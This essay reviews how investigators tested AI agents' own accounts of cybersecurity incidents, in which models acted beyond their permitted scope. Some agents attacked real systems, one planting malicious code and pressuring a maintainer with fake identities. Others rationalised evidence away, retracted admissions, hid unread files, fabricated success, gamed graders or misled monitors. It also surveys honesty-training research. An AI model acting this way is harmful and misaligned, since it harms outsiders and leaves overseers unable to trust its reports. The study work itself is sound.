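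In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The Next Web's article about the assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still gave the older explanation, that the environment had misled the model by accident "and the model believed it".

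The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was more careful about a separate incident it disclosed on 4 August. In tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". They had little more than transcripts to go on, so they could not responsibly have claimed more.

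### Four ways to check a model's word

Anthropic's September assessment used four methods and stated limits for each.

| Method | What the investigators did | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compared the chain of thought with the actions | Models do not write down everything they are thinking |
| Inserting questions | Cut the transcript at some step, added a question from a human, and sampled answers | The wording changes the answers, and the answers may be biased |
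| Editing and resampling | Changed the evidence or instructions in the transcript and sampled what the model did next | The edits and simulated tool results are imperfect, and earlier harmful actions left in the transcript may encourage more |
| Reading activations | Used two tools to interpret the model's internal activity | One tool can make things up, and the other gives only scores for single words |

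The first activation tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a set of activations into a paragraph of text. The second, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Anthropic treats a concept as meaningfully present when both tools indicate it.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also acknowledges that both, unlike resampling, depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. That seems a good reason to trust resampling more for claims about what an agent would have done. Resampling can go wrong in its details, but it at least lets researchers observe the behaviour in question.

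### How Mythos 5 read its evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

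This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the working agent could skip, and they had not seen the prompt. An agent whose prompt rules out internet access has good reason to assume at first that a convincing website is fake. But that assumption should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and in Mythos 5's answers it grew stronger.

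The investigators paused the run at different steps and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then rose to about 40% after the software compacted the context for a second time. A summary of old material contains no new evidence about the internet, so the model's answers must have depended partly on how its context described the situation.

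Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of its answers when asked about the step where it committed to its plan. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 identified bias in it nearly every time when given the same transcript. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have no special advantage in predicting their own behaviour, though it is easier to criticise another model's reasoning.

### How the question changes the answer

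Anthropic found that answers to a general question such as "What's going on?" often differed from answers to "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its operators would not read the reply, in 27% of answers compared with 13% for an ordinary question.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it writes to people, which may be right, since the evidence was the same both times and only the audience differed. But the private answer isn't necessarily the honest one. A promise of secrecy implies that there is something to confess, and a model could have learned that association from its training text and responded to it without having held anything back before. Most of the private answers still acknowledged no harm. The experiment shows that an answer given to the operators can express less concern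 than a differently worded question would bring out, but not which answer better matches whatever guided the model's actions.

Follow-up questions revealed plainer inconsistencies. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After being reminded that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. The reminder made its first answer inconvenient but gave it no new information about the target.

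An investigator should therefore record the exact wording of every question they ask an agent, including anything it implies about who will read the answer. Asking the question in several ways, each in a separate copy of the conversation, also helps. An incident report should not quote just one of the answers if they disagree, and even answers that agree may be wrong.

### Signs of reality and what the model did

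In the next experiments, Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two points, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the package. At each point, the investigators added signs that the internet was real, added signs that it was fake, or left the transcript unchanged. They measured both what the model wrote and what it did.

At the later point, signs of reality increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. They made no clear difference to its actions. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it saw. In one run, the model noted that the registry looked real or was "a very complete simulation", and proceeded anyway.

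The investigators succeeded with a blunter edit, which added one line to a tool result stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and was not a replica. No run with this line published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The statement "I would not do this to a real system" was therefore roughly true of Mythos 5 when a tool's output had just removed all doubt that the system was real, but false when the model had seen good evidence and written that the target may well be real. Most people would want an agent to stop in the second situation, since real incidents rarely come with a message confirming that the victim exists.

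When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but 40% of the time if three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues something because it has already been doing it.

### The UK institute's version of the test

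In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the institute's own incident. They took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, let the software compact the transcript into a summary, and made up to 16 edits to the summary so that it was clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

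After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which a single line stopped the original plan. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result. The institute put its clarifications in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model then had many turns to drift away from them. The momentum effect would predict this, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. The institute also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

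The gap between the models' answers and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they had said yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The models' answers were not necessarily lies. The copy that answered and the copy that attacked were separate runs, and only the first was asked about harm. Across models, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many runs, then, the model may not have made a judgment about harm that it could later conceal, and may have made one only when asked. Asking an agent "would this hurt anyone?" can show that it is able to see the danger, but not that it considered the danger while it was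 working.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred this from a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been slower to notice bad arguments for that conclusion, much as Fischhoff's students found the reported outcome obvious. But Mythos 5 gave more of the 15 kinds of argument than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. These arguments also became more frequent as the attack went on, although the tool results mostly suggested that the maintainer was real.

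### What the activations added

Readings of Mythos 5's activations gave Anthropic only weak evidence that the model privately doubted what it wrote. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), an autoencoder's description of the activations indicated a real environment. A second method, the template lens, found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

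These figures are consistent with a model that had unspoken doubts, but also with an autoencoder that sometimes describes what the model is looking at, since the websites were real. Interpreting the 19% would require knowing how often the autoencoder gives the same description when a model is looking at a convincing fake.

The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be innocent, because the model may have been writing an argument for continuing, which the tool described accurately. Anthropic treats neither tool's results as decisive. For an incident report, such results are a reason to examine a statement more closely, but not enough to call it false.

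### The research model's promise to stop

The exercise was configured to shut down its target after 24 hours. When it did, the internal research model went looking for the missing machine. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company in a system it had broken into, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

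In follow-up questions, the investigators asked the model whether it would still take the next step if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway.

The model's statement that it would stop if the target were real was usually consistent with its decision to continue. It mostly continued by arguing that the target was simulated, and sometimes by narrowing what it planned to do. To show that the model had contradicted its statement, an investigator would need cases where it accepted that the target was real and attacked anyway.

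Anthropic's resampling came close to that test, and the model did as it had promised whenever the investigators supplied the promise's condition. When they replayed the period of deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model read the evidence correctly and attacked the targets in 0% of runs, though it always continued the exercise by starting to look for another, simulated target. They also replayed the later point where it had originally stopped, beginning its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and it backed off in every run.

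Left to itself, the model seldom met that condition. Resampled from the same later point without any edits, and given up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. A fictional company name lowered this to 0%, as did starting its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated. If the model always stops once it concludes that a target is real and never stops otherwise, the calculation is simple. Let r be the chance that it reaches this conclusion unaided:

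chance of stopping = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r, or about 0.055

This estimate is rough because inserting words into a model's reasoning differs from letting the model produce them itself. Even a neutral opening sentence raised the rate to 14%.

In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, because the model was the most recent of the three and the only one to stop by itself. The 5.5% stopping rate suggests that the decision was partly luck. The chance of stopping could still grow over a long run. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the same mistaken belief carried over from one stretch to the next, the chance might hardly rise. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

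The weak point was therefore how the model read the evidence. Fresh copies judged 66% of what it saw while deliberating to be signs of a real internet, but the model had counted 31% as such in its own reasoning. When the investigators replayed the deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. The evidence was mixed, and some replies arrived implausibly fast, so this case was less extreme than Mythos 5's.

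The model also had no easy way to end the exercise. When the investigators changed its instructions to offer a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its target. This finding is more useful for prevention than any of the model's self-reports. The same problem appeared in a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken its own target and tried to quit, but the command for quitting did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and in the meantime broke into a third party's system.

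### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether its target belonged to a real operating company. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

The investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every answer, the model conceded that the authorisation did not cover such a system, including in one exchange where it had just put the probability that it was authorised at 95%.

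This concession came in response to a leading question, and agreeing was the easy response. The research model similarly admitted to at least some bias in every answer it gave to a message accusing it of dismissing the evidence that the internet was real. Other evidence showed that both concessions happened to be correct. Finding out whether such concessions are informative in general would require putting the same accusations to models that had reasoned well and counting how many confess anyway.

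The edited transcripts are better evidence of what drove Opus 4.7.

| What the investigators added | Runs in which the model acted on the real system | Runs that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business several years old | about 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system prohibiting access | about 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

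Evidence about permission changed the model's behavior a great deal, while more proof that the company was real changed almost nothing, because the model already accepted that. So its first account, that it attacked a real company because it thought this was allowed, was probably a fair description of what guided its actions. It was still a poor excuse, because in re-runs of key moments the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

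### Telling three kinds of error apart

An agent's statement about an incident can mislead in several ways, and they call for different tests.

| What may be wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| False report: the statement does not match what guided the agent | "I was sure it was fake", from an agent that acted on doubts | Change only the audience or wording; compare the answers with actions and activations |
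| Biased belief: the statement matches, but the evidence did not justify it | "Everything pointed to a simulation" | Show the same evidence to fresh copies of the model |
| True conditional, rare condition: the promise holds, but the agent seldom notices that it applies | "I would have stopped if I had known" | Supply the knowledge outright, then count how often the agent reaches it unaided |

The research model's promise is the clearest example of a true conditional whose condition is rarely met, in this case because of a biased belief. Opus 4.7 seems to have reported its belief about permission accurately but formed it carelessly. There is strong evidence that Mythos 5's beliefs were biased. The evidence that it also misreported them is only suggestive, and comes mainly from the private answers, the retracted probabilities and the activation readings. Anthropic found no sign that the model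 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

A reasonable objection to this sorting is that it assumes a model has one belief for its statements to match. Mythos 5 may instead have had several tendencies that different contexts brought out, in which case neither "it knew" nor "it didn't know" would be right. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The tests are still useful because they show what the model does under stated conditions, and an engineer can act on that without settling what it believed.

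The agent in the invented case might write, "If I had known the live service was using this volume, I would not have deleted it." This doesn't name an alternative action, but it is a testable claim about the model. Suppose an investigator adds a tool result stating that the live service is using the volume, and the agent stops in 20 of 20 runs. The investigator then replaces that result with a clue, a record that something wrote data to the volume a minute ago. The agent stops in 2 of 20 runs, and in the other 18 it writes that the test system must still be running. Of 20 fresh copies shown only the record, 16 conclude that the volume is in use.

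The agent's sentence was true, but it was not a reliable way to prevent another deletion. The agent could have had good evidence and still explained it away. A better fix would be for the storage service to show a clear warning before deleting a volume that is in use, or to block the command.

### Simulated tools, model graders and outside review

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the tool results so that nobody would be attacked a second time. This complicates testing whether a model can recognise when something is real, because an agent that decides a simulated website is fake is correct.

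The problem is worst in experiments that simulate a whole incident from the start. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it was too often aware that it was in a simulation. In 89% of runs in their wider set of simulated exercises, it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

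The concern is smaller for Mythos 5. In just 9% of the institute's replays, it considered whether its tool results were simulated, and Anthropic's comparison with fresh copies used tool results from the original run. The resampled actions deserve more caution, especially those that continued for many turns.

Language models also did most of the grading. Anthropic designed its graders and read through the outputs they flagged, but could not check everything by hand. It has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should be so in both. Those comparisons are less reliable if the edit being tested also affects the grader's scores. Anthropic's monitoring results show how this could happen. One of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews finished transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning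 led it to judge that the activity was permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. An investigator could grade the actions with and without the agent's explanation, and have a person read the cases where the grades differ.

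The two investigations were not fully independent. The institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, and the institute used Claude Opus 5 both to run its simulations and to classify the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out alongside the institute's report in October, counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Many of the percentages also describe repeated samples from a single transcript. The research model's 300 answers, for instance, come from one run, so they cannot show how it would behave in a different incident.

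METR, a third party, is meant to check all this. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks that the two can extend. The institute is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. By early December 2026, METR had not published the results of either investigation. It did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but that review drew only on the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but only someone with access to the model's internals can repeat the activation readings.

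## Training models to report their own failures honestly

An agent may give a false account because it lacks the facts, or because training has left it inclined to write something else. Honesty training addresses the second cause. The agent that deleted the volume has its own command in its context, so it can report the deletion, and training can make it more likely to do so. Honesty training can't give the agent facts it never had, such as what was on a label it didn't read.

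### Why training can reward concealment and grovelling

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that a grader scores highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims the job is finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the false claims of full coverage they measured, though they did not test it. They also suggest that training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report. If so, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the two differ only when the work becomes tedious but the claim is still easy to make.

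Graders that check only results can also miss the harm itself. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents had deleted data, corrupted systems or fabricated success even in runs scored as solved. An agent in such a run already has full marks, so reporting the harm can only lower its score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a more direct incentive to bluff, in which a model earns part of its reward for claiming that code is correct, whether or not it is.

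OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To correct this, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. When these models left files unread, they hid or denied it in 93.6% of runs. A narrow correction may be too weak to counteract the rest of training.

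Grovelling could have a similar origin. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that training on human ratings rewards answers people like, which aren't always true. An angry user may well prefer "I remember your rule and I violated it" to "I can't tell whether your rule was still in my context." Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains confessions like the one Yue received. Either way, a false confession misleads an investigator as much as a denial does, so training has to discourage both.

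### Confessions

Joglekar and colleagues introduced OpenAI's confessions method in 2025. After the model answers, it is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. The answer is rewarded as usual. A language-model judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the answer's reward. A model that cheated and fooled the grader therefore keeps the reward for its answer, and gets a higher reward for its confession if it admits to cheating.

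The method relies on the assumption that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. This is plausible for blatant misconduct, because a cover story has to fit everything else in the transcript, but less so when the judge can't check the claim.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that differed from those in training and were designed to make it invent facts, disobey instructions, scheme or game graders. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. That figure is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it can be low even if a model often hides its misbehavior. For example, a model that misbehaved in 10% of responses and hid half of those cases would score 5%.

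The model already confessed fairly well before confession training, and training improved this only modestly. False confessions became slightly more common on some tests. The researchers examined mistaken confessions from before and after training and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. Training may therefore have made the reports more thorough without making the model much more honest. These tests can't show how confession training would affect a model that would otherwise lie.

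Another of their experiments comes closer. A model was learning to trick a weak grader into accepting answers with the wrong number of words in each line. As it got better at this, the share of wrong answers it confessed to rose towards 100%. The researchers did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the rise the reward caused.

### Training on admitted mistakes

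In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In each conversation, the assistant gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers then gave the trained model long tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a student to hand over an email address while tutoring them, and told it never to disclose that objective.

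Before this training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, although the objective was in its context and it could have reported it truthfully. After training, it nearly always admitted the objective, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false admissions into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. It pursued the objective as successfully as before.

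The model confessed to what it had been told to do, even when it had failed to do it. If an agent reports that "my objective was to collect the email address", an investigator still needs to check the log to see whether the agent collected it.

As a side effect, the training also teaches the model to give wrong answers so that it has something to admit. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the original trained model got 43% of questions wrong on a set that GPT-4.1 could answer, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 itself. In 2026 they tried replacing the planted errors with the model's own mistakes. This cut the error rate to 11%, compared with 48% for their version of the original recipe, but it also removed most of the benefit. They told each model to defend its answer and hide any mistake, then measured how much more often it confessed to a wrong answer than to a right one. The gap was 48 percentage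 points with planted errors and 5 with the model's own, which was no better than without training. They tested two explanations for this, but neither held up.

The original recipe therefore works better for a separate copy of the model that only reads finished transcripts. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy was slightly worse at detecting secret objectives than a trained agent questioned about its own run, and it recovered noticeably fewer details.

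*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study, compared several ways to make models more honest in five settings where they state things they believe to be false. According to a summary of the study, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, while training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%. The study also tested a separate block of output in which the model was trained only to be honest, similar to OpenAI's confessions. This worked no better than making the model's ordinary answers more honest, and the models told the same lies inside the block.

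### A reviewer that can be switched off

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter stays off while the model works, so the model behaves as it did before. Afterwards the operator turns the adapter on, adds an instruction to review the response, and gets a written review with a verdict of pass or fail. The operator removes the review from the conversation so that it can't influence the next turn.

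They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its grader and to deny doing so. One such quirk was giving higher scores to answers that included irrelevant population figures.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, as an outside reader | 46.1% | 98.3% |
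| The same model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Dietz and colleagues take the result as evidence that the adapter reaches knowledge hidden from outside readers. It probably does, but that knowledge may be a stored fact about the grader's quirks that the model learned in training and the ordinary Llama did not. An agent that deletes a volume on a wrong guess may have no such fact to retrieve. The method's main weakness suggests the same limit. The adapter detected fabricated statistics poorly unless its training included them, perhaps because a model can invent a number without representing it as false. All the training conversations had a single turn, so the method's value for long agent runs is unknown.

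### What these methods leave unrewarded

Confessions, self-report training and Split Personality Training all reward a model for admitting what it did or was trying to do. A judge scoring the apology for the deleted volume can't check the claim that reading the label would have protected production, and might reward the apology for sounding contrite.

Some researchers train models on counterfactuals about their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would have changed their response, using labels from actually re-running the models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's description of its behaviour agree with what it does in a separate conversation. Both methods concern what the model would have done. No published method appears to reward an agent for accurate claims about what would have happened if it had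 acted differently.

### Using replays as the reward

Replays could supply that reward. An operator would take a past failure, choose a decision point and an alternative action, and ask the agent for the probability that the harm would still have happened. After the agent answered, the operator would restore the situation and carry out the alternative. The agent would receive a higher reward for a lower Brier score.

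In the invented case, 18 of the 20 replays with a label check lost the data anyway, so the agent's possible claims about a check would score as follows:

| Claim | Stated probability of loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Production would not have been affected" | 0 | 0.90 |
| "There was an even chance of losing the data" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "The data would probably have been lost anyway" | 0.9 | 0.09 |

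This penalises the confident apology heavily. But the agent never read the label, so it could reach 0.9 only by luck. It would be fairer to ask for two probabilities, one for each possible label, and to run replays with each label. The best answers are then 0.1 for "production" and 0.9 for "test", and an agent earns the reward by knowing how the outcome depends on the label.

The method needs surprisingly few replays per incident. If c is the stated probability, p the true one, and the operator compares c with the rate of harm in n replays, then:

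expected squared error = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The agent still does best by stating p, even when n is 1. Extra replays only shrink the last term, which is noise. When p is 0.9, that term is 0.09 with one replay and 0.0045 with 20. A training budget would probably do more good spread over many incidents than concentrated on a few, although investigating a particular incident still takes many runs.

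The reward should also depend on specific claims. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident details that were often wrong.

### What could go wrong

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues paid $1 to $2 for each investigation of 5 to 15 experiments, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. The labels came from re-runs, so they were valid even when the investigator was weak. But each re-run produced only a single response, while a replay has to restore a storage system and let an agent continue for dozens of steps, which will usually cost far more.

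An agent that picks its own alternatives could also learn to pick uninformative ones. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse on an even chance than on a certainty, so the agent would do best with claims such as "if I had stopped, I would not have deleted the volume." One remedy is to reward only the improvement over a reference forecaster that has read the same log. If the reference states b, the expected reward is:

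(b − p)² − (c − p)²

The noise cancels out, and an obvious claim earns nothing because the reference gets it right too.

Someone other than the agent should still choose the alternatives, and that person may favour whatever is easy to simulate. Copying a volume is simple to replay, but asking a user requires a stand-in for the user, so an agent trained on those alternatives would get much more practice with storage than with people. The data that Karvonen and colleagues built has a related bias. They counted a claim as true if the change moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15, and they left out everything in between. The clear labels make a good test, but many real precautions have effects in the omitted range.

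The agent may also learn what works in replays rather than what works in the real world. If simulated users are more cooperative than real ones, training will reward the agent for claiming that asking would have helped, and it will become more confident in that claim. Replays that restore the original situation incorrectly would also mislead the agent.

A model may learn to be honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught versions of o3 what their grader rewarded. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke explicit promises in 9% of runs, far less often than when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Operators should also test an agent's accounts of its failures in settings where it has no reason to expect a replay.

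Scoring an agent's claims doesn't penalize it for what it leaves out. Anthropic notes that lie detectors have this limitation because they score only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An agent could earn a perfect replay score while omitting the alternative that would have reflected worst on it, so the operator has to set the questions and count a missing answer as a bad one.

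### Describing a model that training has changed

Training a model on its own record may also change the behaviour that the record describes. For example, an agent trained on replays might learn to report that it deletes volumes on a guess, but the same training might stop it from doing so. Its description of itself would then be out of date.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with models that had to say how their answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed from the prompt. The correct answers came from the model's behaviour before training and stayed fixed throughout. During training, the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour:

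total loss = error in explanations + λ × drift in behaviour

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases on multiple-choice questions, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. With λ at zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

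The objection is serious but has a partial answer, at least for short responses to single prompts. Nobody has shown the same for agents on long tasks. The result also creates a problem after an incident. An investigator wants to know about the model that deleted the volume, but a retrained model whose explanations track its new behaviour will describe itself instead. The operator should keep the old version for resampling. An adapter like that of Dietz and colleagues avoids the problem because training it doesn't change the working model.

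A model rewarded for agreement between its description and its behaviour, as in *Self-CTRL*, can earn the reward by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match. If an agent writes that it always checks labels and then starts to check them, its behaviour has improved, but the statement was still false when the agent wrote it.

### Whether penalties destroy candour

Operators want agents to admit faults and also want to remove those faults through training. If they use the admissions to decide what to penalise, agents may learn to stop admitting faults.

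Aviation has faced this problem for decades. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Denmark adopted a similar approach by law in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase, but its size suggests that fear had kept many controllers quiet.

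A model doesn't need to fear anything for the same thing to happen, because training makes penalised outputs rarer whether or not the model foresees the penalty. Suppose an agent has committed a fault that carries a penalty F, that a review of the log would find the fault with probability d, and that an honest account earns a reward h. If an admission always brings the penalty, the agent's expected reward is h − F for admitting the fault and −dF for hiding it. Admitting it pays only if:

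h > (1 − d)F

Suppose a model is penalised F for a known fault and rewarded h for reporting it honestly. To favour reporting, h must exceed 0.7F if the log reveals 30% of faults, but only 0.05F if it reveals 95%, so better logs reduce the reward needed to encourage candour. OpenAI's confessions method removes the conflict by not letting the confession affect the reward for the answer, so any positive h is enough.

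The aviation comparison is limited because the American waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and many agent incidents are closer to accidents than to the minor lapses that pilots usually report. An operator can still use the storage service's log to penalise the deletion of the volume by the same amount whether or not the agent admitted it. The operator can then score the agent's account separately.

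## Writing an account that others can check

An operator can score an account only if it contains claims that later evidence could contradict. "If I had checked, production would not have been affected" is such a claim, but it lacks a probability, a condition and a test. An agent can do much better by following a fixed procedure.

### The procedure

1. Stop, and keep the evidence. The agent cancels anything harmful it has set running, then changes nothing else. Somebody saves the log and the context before trying a rollback, which at Replit would have reverted the conversation too.
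2. Report the harm at once. The first message needs to cover only what happened, what it may have affected and what the reader should do first.
3. Give the sequence of events, with a log entry for each.
4. Offer reasons as hypotheses, each with a way to test it.
5. List the alternatives that the agent had the tools, permissions and information to choose.
6. Predict the outcome of each alternative before anyone replays it, and give the basis for the prediction.
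7. Name what is unknown, and who could find out.
8. Correct the account when results arrive, by adding to it and leaving the original text in place.

The first two steps are urgent because recovery may have a deadline. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard. A repair attempt can also overwrite data that the storage company could otherwise have recovered. For the deleted volume, the first message might read: "I deleted storage volume data-2 at 14:32. The live service went down a minute later and may have been using it. Please ask the storage company to preserve the volume before anyone attempts a repair. I have stopped."

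An agent may not stop by itself, so the surrounding software should be able to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

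### Why the predictions come first

If a model is asked after a replay what it would have predicted, the result may already be in its context. The students in Fischhoff's study could not set aside an outcome they had read about, even when he told them to. If a model has just read "18 losses in 20" and then writes that it expected the check to fail, its statement is not a prediction.

People may also change the question after seeing the results. Copying the volume saves the data but not the service, so an investigator who already favours copying might decide afterwards that "harm" meant lost data. The record should therefore set the definition of harm and the number of replays in advance, along with the probabilities. It should be timestamped and stored where the agent cannot edit it. A file of forecasts needs the same protection as the tools for observing agents. In October 2026 METR argued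 that companies should treat those tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs have started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

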